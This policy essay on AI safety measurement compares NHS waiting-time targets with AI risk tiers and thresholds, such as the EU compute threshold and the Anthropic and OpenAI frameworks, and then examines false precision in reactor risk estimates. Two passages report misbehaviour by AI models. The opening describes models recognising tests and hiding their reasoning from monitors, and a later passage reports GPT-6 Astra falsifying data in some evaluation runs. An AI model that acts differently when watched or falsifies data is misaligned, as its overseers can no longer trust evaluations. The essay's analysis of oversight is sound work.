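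Testers find out whether models recognise a test mainly by reading the models' written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable as evidence. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected. The number of models that mention a test is therefore only a minimum for the number that recognise it, and a fall in that count could mean that fewer models notice tests or that fewer write down what they notice.

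### Targets in English hospitals

If a measure always stopped being a good measure once it became a target, as Strathern wrote, no safety target would be worth setting. The English health service is a good test of this because its targets in the early 2000s were strict, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland chose not to copy them.

In England, patients who needed planned surgery often waited more than a year. The government set a maximum wait of 18 months for March 2001 and lowered it in steps to six months by the end of 2005. It also rated every hospital and ambulance organisation from zero to three stars each year, based on about 50 measures, a few of which mattered most. Managers of failing organisations could lose their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call the system "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet planning.

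Reported performance improved sharply. In 2002, 23% of emergency department patients spent more than four hours there, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Ambulance services had been expected since 1996 to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only 40%. In the first year that the target counted towards star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

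Bevan and Hood also found plenty of gaming:

- Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. At some, the times bunched at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had rewritten times of between eight and nine.
- Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until the emergency department could be sure of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.
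- For 2004/05, official figures put the share of patients seen within four hours at 96%. In a survey, only 77% of patients said they had been.
- One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision.

Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine. The government had left what they call an "audit hole", because most of the data came from the organisations being assessed and no one checked it systematically.

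Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, answered much of that question for planned surgery. England and Scotland had shared a health policy until 1999, so they compared the change in England after the targets with the change in Scotland over the same years (a difference-in-differences method). The average English wait fell by 13 days relative to Scotland, and the wait at the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of patients exceeded, fell by 55 days.

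Much of that gap arose because Scottish waits grew longer and English ones did not, so the result depends on Scotland being a good guide to what would have happened in England without the targets. Waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed a similar path to Scotland's, which suggests that it was. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) used Wales for the comparison and also found that the English targets shortened waits. Planned admissions in England rose by 11% relative to Scotland, so hospitals did not shorten waits by treating fewer people. Propper and colleagues also did not find that urgent patients had lost their places in the queue or that more patients were dying.

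Propper and colleagues did find some manipulation. A hospital could remove patients from the list or suspend them as unready for treatment, and their waits then stopped counting towards the target. They compared English hospitals by the share of patients whose waits would soon breach the target. Each extra percentage point led an average hospital to admit about 40 more patients a quarter, remove 14 more from the list and suspend 8 more. Some of the removals may have been legitimate corrections to the list. But the death rates cover only patients whom hospitals treated, so they would not reflect harm to anyone who was removed and never treated.

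On this evidence, the target for planned surgery worked, despite some gaming. Gwyn Bevan, who had helped document the gaming, later argued in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009) that targets had brought real improvements in care.

### When a target still helps

Pressure on managers explains both the improvements and the gaming. The eight-minute target had little effect during the years when managers faced no consequences for missing it. Once they could lose their jobs over it, ambulances arrived sooner, but staff also altered records. A safety target that carries no consequences will probably neither cause harm nor improve safety.

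AI training can put far more pressure on a measure than a hospital manager can, because a training run can adjust a model against a score many thousands of times, while a manager can try only a handful of tricks in a quarter. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that Goodhart effects grow as the proxy is optimised harder. A safety test will therefore stay informative for longer if the developer doesn't train on it or use it to choose between versions, and a regulator should ask whether the developer has done either.

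How close the proxy is to the goal also matters. A shorter wait is a large part of what hip replacement patients want, and the most direct way to shorten it is to operate sooner. An ambulance's arrival within eight minutes is further from the goal, which is the patient's recovery. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, services later had to stand down one in four vehicles before they arrived, and reviewers chose to design new targets around patients' needs. The star ratings were even further from the goal. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care.

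A close proxy for AI safety might be how quickly a company fixes a serious flaw after someone reports it. The easiest way to improve that number is usually to fix flaws faster, whereas a company can raise its score on a published list of harmful prompts without making the model safer against any others. But the company could also improve its response time by classifying fewer flaws as serious. Ambulance services could similarly choose which emergency calls to class as life-threatening, and the share they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

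Some of this gaming was discovered because people had evidence besides the headline figure. Inspectors looked at the full spread of response times, and pollsters asked patients how long they had waited. Bevan and Hood recommend regular data audits, more in-person visits and some randomness in what inspectors check, just as drivers may know where speed cameras are but not which ones are on. An AI regulator could draw its test questions at random from a large secret pool and ask to see results for every version tested. It could also look for scores clustered just on the safe side of a threshold, since companies have an incentive not to report crossing it.

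Those checks would be more reliable at catching a developer that had tuned its model to the test than at catching a model that recognised the test. Detecting recognition requires a comparison with real use, like the one Hsu and Arnesen made, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use. Patients could tell a pollster how long they had waited, but most records of what an AI system does in use belong to the company that runs it. An outside auditor would need a right of access to those records to repeat the comparison.

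## Risk tiers and thresholds that trigger action

Waiting-time targets changed what English hospitals did because each target attached a consequence to a cut-off. AI companies and governments do the same when they sort models into risk tiers and decide in advance what each tier requires.

### The parts of a tier and its two costs

A tier needs a measurement, a cut-off and a required response. In ASL-3, a tier in Anthropic's safety policy, the measurement is mainly a set of tests of what a model can do in biology and chemistry. The cut-off is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The response is a set of safeguards, including filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model. An executive doesn't have to understand the tests to know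 that a model past the cut-off needs the safeguards.

Any cut-off hides large differences between models on the same side of it and exaggerates small differences between models on opposite sides. Suppose a regulator gives models a hacking test with 100 tasks and requires stricter security for any model that completes at least 50. A model that completes 51 faces the same rules as one that completes 98, although the second is far more dangerous. Models that complete 49 and 51 face different rules, although luck could easily explain the gap. Adding more tiers reduces the first problem but worsens the second, because more near-identical models end up on opposite sides of a boundary.

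### When a matrix ranks risks backwards

Many organisations set their tiers with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side, severity on the other, and a rating in each cell. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Louis Anthony Cox, 2008) shows that such a grid can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

Suppose a company calls a risk "likely" if its probability is above 50% and "major" if the loss would exceed $50 million, on a scale that stops at $100 million. It rates a risk High if both labels apply, Medium if one does and Low if neither does.

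| Risk | Chance | Loss if it happens | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system leaks customer records | 40% | $35 million | Low | $14 million |
| A chatbot promises refunds in error | 60% | $15 million | Medium | $9 million |

The company would deal with the chatbot first, although the leak has the larger expected loss. It can't justify this order by a special concern about large losses, because the leak is also more severe.

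Cox's argument extends beyond these two rows. In both, the chance and the loss (as a share of $100 million) add up to 0.75. If every risk the company faced followed that pattern, every Low risk would have an expected loss of at least $12.5 million and every Medium risk one of at most $12.5 million, so the company would rank its risks better by tossing a coin than by using the ratings.

The matrix fails this badly only when likely risks tend to be mild and severe ones unlikely. AI risks fit that pattern quite well, since chatbots make minor mistakes every day, while catastrophes are expected to be rare. The main AI companies mostly avoid the problem by leaving likelihood out and rating only what a model could do. A minister therefore can't use their tiers to judge how likely anyone is to misuse the model.

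### Counting operations

The simplest AI threshold uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

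Lawmakers had good reasons to choose compute. A developer can estimate it before training begins by multiplying the model's number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. Compute is hard to fake because there are invoices for the chips and electricity. Models trained with more compute also tended to be more capable. When negotiators agreed on the figure in December 2023, the Commission said that it covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, the models that worried people most.

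If compute is the only criterion, the threshold can put stricter rules on the weaker of two models, as two models from 2024 show. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, but V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the total was about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. V3 still did better on most of the tests that DeepSeek published.

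The threshold misses some capable models because developers keep finding more efficient methods. They can train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let a model reason for longer before it responds, which uses compute only after training. The threshold also covers a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks compute, had counted more than 30 models above it by June 2025. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. If the compute behind leading models keeps growing four- or fivefold a year, as Epoch AI has estimated, the higher figure delays this problem by only about a year and a half.

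The AI Act allows for these errors. The Commission can add a model below the compute threshold, a developer can argue that its model above the threshold is not a systemic risk, and the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Compute works reasonably well here because it is used only to identify which developers must answer further questions, but it would be a poor basis for banning a model.

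### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic tried to put its thresholds much closer to the harm. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a name that echoes laboratory biosafety levels. Once a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic had to have the next level of safeguards in place, and it committed to pause development and deployment if it did not. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined until it knew more about stronger models. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

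Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2025 let the company deploy a model with only ASL-2 safeguards if it could show that the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, it had to act as though the model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good case that the biological risk was low, so it turned on the ASL-3 safeguards.

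Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" about the biological risk from its models. The models pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low. Nor can it make a convincing case that the risk is high, because a model that passes a knowledge test may still be little use to someone at a laboratory bench. Anthropic supported a large trial with real laboratory work, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

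How much this ambiguity matters depends on the response. Someone who wants to minimise expected losses should act when the probability that a model is dangerous exceeds the cost of the response divided by the harm it would prevent. Suppose a dangerous model would do $10 billion of harm. Safeguards that cost $100 million are worthwhile if the probability is above 1%, but a pause that costs $4 billion is worthwhile only if it is above 40%. Evidence that puts the probability between 5% and 30% justifies the safeguards but not the pause. A company that pauses alone needs stronger evidence, because its pause will prevent less harm if a rival releases an equally dangerous model.

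ASL-3 still worked as a trigger despite the ambiguity about whether the threshold had been crossed. The ambiguity did more damage to another of Anthropic's aims, that of persuading governments and other companies to act when a threshold is crossed, because "we can't rule it out" is a weak argument to take to a legislature.

### The pressure not to declare a crossing

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid finding that a model had crossed a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the policy's revision, describes the problem in a personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Staff understood the higher levels to require protection against state-backed thieves, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without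 pausing development, potentially for years, or taking a similarly drastic step.

Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have badly damaged the company, with little public benefit in Karnofsky's view. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but the pressure he describes is close to what Campbell predicted in the 1970s about numbers that carry heavy consequences, and people inside companies rarely admit to it.

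Anthropic's models were already close to one threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic abolished the threshold in its new policy. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, which met at least part of that requirement. But outsiders could not tell whether the model was just below the threshold or just above it.

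### What version 3.0 changed, and why

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards but stopped setting out higher levels, because Anthropic had found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". The policy separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic recommended for the industry, and moved the most demanding security standards into the recommendations. It also dropped the wording that had implied a pause.

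Anthropic and Karnofsky give several reasons for these changes:

- **Measurement.** Tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and nobody can specify years ahead which tests and safeguards will be right.
- **Competition.** If one company pauses and the others don't, the least careful developers set the pace.
- **Politics.** Governments have moved slowly on AI safety and have given priority to growth and competitiveness.
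- **Feasibility.** The research organisation RAND says that its highest security standard for protecting models is "currently not possible".

The policy attributes the change mainly to "a collective action problem", while Karnofsky says it was mainly about correcting design flaws.

If every developer had to follow the same rules but the tests were as ambiguous as they are now, no company would fall behind its rivals by pausing, and the ambiguity would be a reason to develop better tests rather than abolish the pause. If the tests were perfect but rivals kept going, Anthropic's argument against pausing alone would be as strong as ever. Anthropic therefore gave up its detailed levels because of measurement problems, but gave up the pause because of competition and politics. Competition also creates most of the pressure not to declare a crossing, since a pause was so damaging only because others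 would have carried on. A law that bound every developer could remove that pressure, but it would still need tests that work.

### What later versions changed

Anthropic had published four more versions by July 2026, and none of them restored the escalating levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a delay in only two situations. In one, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Otherwise Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" if that would make its models safer. The policy once relied on measurements of Anthropic's own models, but both situations depend on evidence about competitors, which is harder to get. Anthropic expects that it will often have too little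 to tell whether they apply. Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic last updated its policy page on December 2, 2026.

Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research:

| Version | When a model or the company crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two lines: a model can fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, or can dramatically accelerate the growth of AI systems |
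| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | As before, but "progress" now clearly means AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or Anthropic sees or expects a doubled rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration |

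In Version 3.4's example, AI normally improves ninefold in a year, on a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. Doubling that rate means improving 81-fold in a year, because two normal years give 9 × 9. Even with this definition, Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from it. In Anthropic's own example, a factor of 1.97 means about 76-fold progress in a year and a factor of two means 81-fold, and nobody can measure AI progress finely enough to tell them apart.

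METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold in July. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. More openness would help outsiders follow the argument but might not settle it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

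On November 9 Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement of the declaration. The statements are compatible, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's rate of progress, but a busy official could easily read only one of them.

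The declaration fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company will be more honest about risk when honesty has milder consequences. Under the current policy, a company that meets the threshold must pursue goals for security, monitoring and testing, but does not have to stop. However, a company that is selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose its risks, so the gentler policy may not be the reason for the declaration.

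Later that month Anthropic slowed down, though no rule required it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), still rejected a halt to AI development but argued for slowing down enough to proceed safely. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed the first main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

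In February Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. Anthropic's delay doesn't contradict him, since the policy didn't require the delay. Better evidence against his view is that a possible "Critical" rating prompted OpenAI's decision in August to slow Astra's development.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In its old policy, Anthropic publicly committed to holding back any model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate safeguards. Many readers took that as a promise to stop. Williams and Freund report two complaints from critics. Some say that Anthropic made the commitment look more binding than it was. Others say that the commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests, and that Anthropic broke it.

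The text partly supports both sides, because the promise always had an exception, but few people would look where it was written. From the start, a footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave.

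Karnofsky argues in defence that a pause was never a main purpose of such policies. He thinks that rigid commitments can tie a company to measures that turn out to do little for safety, and that staff who find a rule unreasonable will follow its wording but ignore its purpose. He would rather companies set ambitious but achievable public goals and face embarrassment if they miss them.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They worry that it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also regret losing a signal, because a company that stopped work would alarm people in a way a published report would not. But they had never thought a pause likely, and on balance they prefer honesty about that to a commitment Anthropic wouldn't keep.

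The expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index instead want thresholds that are quantitative and enforceable. Anthropic's experience supports making thresholds enforceable more than it supports making them quantitative. Well-informed people disagreed about whether the company had reached its threshold even though it was defined as a factor of two. Government enforcement would address the competitive problem directly, because no developer could gain by ignoring a threshold that stopped the others.

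Much of this dispute is about whether a promise does any good before anyone has to keep it. Karnofsky believes the old policy made Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with weapons. He credits the publicly declared goal more than the threat of a pause, but both were in force at the time, so nobody can tell which one caused the improvement. Anthropic now has the goals without the threat, and if its safeguards stop improving, the critics will have a stronger case.

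### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical"

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework keeps a short scale of named levels and rates models in three areas. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

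| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work of making one without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
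| AI self-improvement | Helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI's tiers don't line up with Anthropic's. OpenAI's example of Critical self-improvement is a fivefold speed-up in progress, while Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. A company whose progress tripled in speed would probably pass Anthropic's threshold but fall short of OpenAI's Critical tier. A minister who hears that one company has "met its threshold" and another is "not at Critical" therefore can't conclude that the first is further along.

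The framework also has an exit, since OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a High-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in August 2026 because it couldn't rule that level out. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) provided stronger evidence on December 1. The institute had built a well-protected simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, each took over the network without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, never succeeded.

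UK AISI concluded that the result supports the Critical rating for both models. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The testers also turned off the models' safeguards, which is right for measuring what the models can do but doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get them to do. A test on a single simulated network can't show that a model could break into "many" critical systems, as one part of OpenAI's definition requires.

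Even so, this is much better evidence than anyone has for the biological tiers. Testers can build a network and let a model attack it without hurting anyone, so the test closely resembles a real attack. In biology they have only proxies, such as quizzes and harmless laboratory tasks. The zone of ambiguity is therefore likely to be wider in biology, and a policy that requires the same standard of proof in both fields will trigger action too late in one of them. OpenAI's precaution also looks better in hindsight, since the company acted nearly four months before the institute published its result, but one good call doesn't show how often acting on doubt would lead to a false alarm.

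### The case for bright lines

A bright line is a rule clear enough that most people can agree on whether someone has crossed it. Its main advantage is that people choose it before they know what they will have to give up to follow it. On the day of a release, a board is thinking about revenue, waiting customers and close rivals, and it can easily find a reason to make an exception. If the company has already published the line, the board has to explain any decision to cross it.

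A bright line also lets outsiders see a breach. If Anthropic had kept its old policy and trained a model past a threshold without the required safeguards, a journalist could have reported it in one sentence. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken a promise to "strongly consider" something. Clear rules help people inside a company too, because an engineer who wants to delay a launch can point to the policy instead of having to win an argument about risk against more senior colleagues.

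Karnofsky objects that a company may set its threshold in the wrong place and then be bound by it. That is a good reason to let someone revise the threshold, as the European Commission can with its compute figure, but a weaker reason to let the company do it, especially when the company is close to crossing it.

The harder problem is that the clearest thresholds tend to be the least closely tied to harm. Anyone with the training records can check whether a developer used more than 10^25 operations, but this reveals little about how dangerous the model is. A doubling in the pace of AI research would matter a great deal, but METR couldn't say with confidence whether Anthropic had reached that threshold, even after seeing the private evidence. OpenAI's Critical tier for cybersecurity comes closest to being both easy to check and closely tied to harm, because the institute could turn part of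 the definition into a test and run it.

One way around the problem is to choose a response that is easy enough to adopt without first proving danger. According to Lotz, Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using the model in research to improve its successors. An auditor with access to the company's records could check the wait by comparing two dates. But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and it describes the waiting period as an experiment, so it can end the practice at any time.

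## False precision in risk estimates: lessons from reactors and the Space Shuttle

METR put the speed-up in Anthropic's research at 1.97, just short of a threshold of two, although nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. Nuclear regulators and NASA managers had similar trouble decades earlier estimating how often a reactor would melt down or a Space Shuttle would fail. Their estimates are easier to judge because reviewers later critiqued them in detail and accidents tested some of them.

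### Precision, accuracy and calibration

Suppose a power company asks two engineers how many of its 1,000 valves will fail next year. One says 12.4, and the other is 90% sure the number will be between 30 and 60. By the end of the year, 41 have failed.

The first engineer's answer is more precise (stated more exactly), but the second engineer's is more accurate (closer to the truth). Judging calibration takes many answers. If the second engineer is well calibrated, about nine in ten of her 90% ranges will contain the true number.

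False precision means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence supports. Needless decimal places are the obvious form, but a range that is too narrow is also falsely precise. If only half of the second engineer's 90% ranges contained the truth, she would be understating her uncertainty, even though giving a range seems more cautious than giving a single number. A falsely precise figure can still be right by luck.

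The company can check its engineers' record every year. Nobody can check estimates of meltdowns or AI catastrophes that way, so a decision-maker has to look at how the estimator arrived at the figure.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Engineers who calculate the chance of an accident usually know that their inputs are uncertain. If a valve might fail once in 1,000 uses or once in 3,000, they can run the calculation both ways and report a range. That range reflects the uncertainty in the inputs, but not the chance that the model leaves out a way of failing or that someone made a mistake in the calculation. In 1999, for example, NASA lost a Mars probe because a contractor's software used imperial units and NASA's used metric ones.

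Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that includes both kinds of uncertainty:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". A report on a risk gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound, but the reader wants P(X), the overall chance.

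In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so the reader allows only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. The table shows how the result changes with the report's figure and the chance that the argument is flawed, keeping the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed at one in a thousand.

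| Report's estimate | Chance that the argument is flawed | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | Still about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 |

Checking the argument more thoroughly cuts the total risk estimate tenfold, while refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion barely changes it. Correcting for possible flaws in the argument hardly matters when the estimated risk is one in ten.

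A one-in-a-thousand allowance for error is probably too small. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, about 1 to 2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error, even though such errors can kill.

A flawed argument could overstate a risk as easily as understate it, and Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary estimates. But when the estimate is one in a billion, nearly every other possible value is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the overall risk estimate. They argue that a second, independent argument greatly reduces the problem. If each of two arguments has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

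The formula's weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is usually a guess. Changing that guess from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the total to about two in a billion. The formula is therefore better for showing when a tiny estimate shouldn't be trusted than for replacing it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes an extreme case, in which a physicist speaking at Oxford put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster below 10^-40. No human argument is reliable enough to justify an estimate that small, even though the disaster may well be practically impossible.

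The same reasoning applies to tests of AI models. Apollo Research saw GPT-6 Astra falsify data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, but Astra often recognised that it was being tested. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this recognition made the result worthless, and that in that case Astra would falsify data in 36% of runs, as its predecessor did. The estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.17% + 0.1 × 36%, or about 3.8%, more than 20 times the measured rate. Both assumptions are illustrative, but quoting 0.17% as Astra's rate in real use assumes there is no chance that the test was worthless.

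### How the Reactor Safety Study produced its figures

By the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission badly wanted to quantify the risk of a reactor accident. In 1957 it had published a worst-case estimate of 3,400 deaths without calculating its probability, and opponents of nuclear power quoted the figure constantly. Attempts to calculate the probability had gone poorly. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that General Electric put the chance of one kind of emergency shutdown failure below one in 400 trillion. A government adviser called this "nonsense", and other experts' estimates ranged from one in 100 to one in 10,000. A shared manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

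The commission hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a proper study, which took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over the regulation of reactors, published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400.

Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works or fails. A fault tree runs backwards from the failure of one system to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The team used the fault trees to estimate the probabilities of the event tree's branches.

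Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and either of two emergency pumps can keep the reactor cool. If each pump fails once in 100 uses and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. The chance of a meltdown by this route is one in 10 million a year. But if one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as careless maintenance of both pumps, both fail about once in 1,000 uses and the meltdown becomes about ten times as likely. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it was the hardest part of the study to estimate.

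The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400, 1975) added up the routes to a meltdown and estimated the chance at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, far higher than the one in a million that regulators had been assuming. It also found that most meltdowns would kill few people or none.

### Reactors and meteors

Few people read the full study. According to its 12-page executive summary, the chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people was one in a million per year, the same as the chance that a meteor would strike an American population centre and kill as many. A table listed a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident as one in 5 billion, compared with one in 2 million for lightning and one in 4,000 for motor vehicles.

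There was plenty of data on road deaths, but no meteor had killed 1,000 Americans, so the meteor comparison set one calculated figure beside another. The main comparisons also covered only deaths soon after an accident, according to a footnote. A table later in the summary estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would cause 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. The text mostly gave single figures, while the uncertainty in the probabilities, a factor of five either way, appeared in notes under the graphs.

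Wellock traces these comparisons to James Ramey, a commissioner who saw that the study could be useful for public relations. Ramey had a section added comparing nuclear risks with everyday ones, and that section became the executive summary.

### What the Lewis review found

After complaints in Congress that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, the NRC asked seven experts to review it. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group, which included past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) published their findings as the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

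The reviewers could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The team had probably underestimated common-cause failures, but it had also given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency. The reviewers were sure, however, that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They judged a factor of five too small but could not say what the right factor was. The team had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty.

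Their most striking example concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core. The team needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail, and a single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, all three would fail once in a trillion attempts. If 1% of single-rod failures also involved the other two rods, all three would fail once in a million attempts. The team had no good way to choose between these figures, so it took their geometric mean, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given roughly one in a million. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind", and that it kept a large uncertainty out of the rest of the calculation.

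In *Nuclear Reactors*, a 1979 broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that Rasmussen's findings might be right even though nobody could tell. The reviewers therefore objected more to false precision than to inaccuracy.

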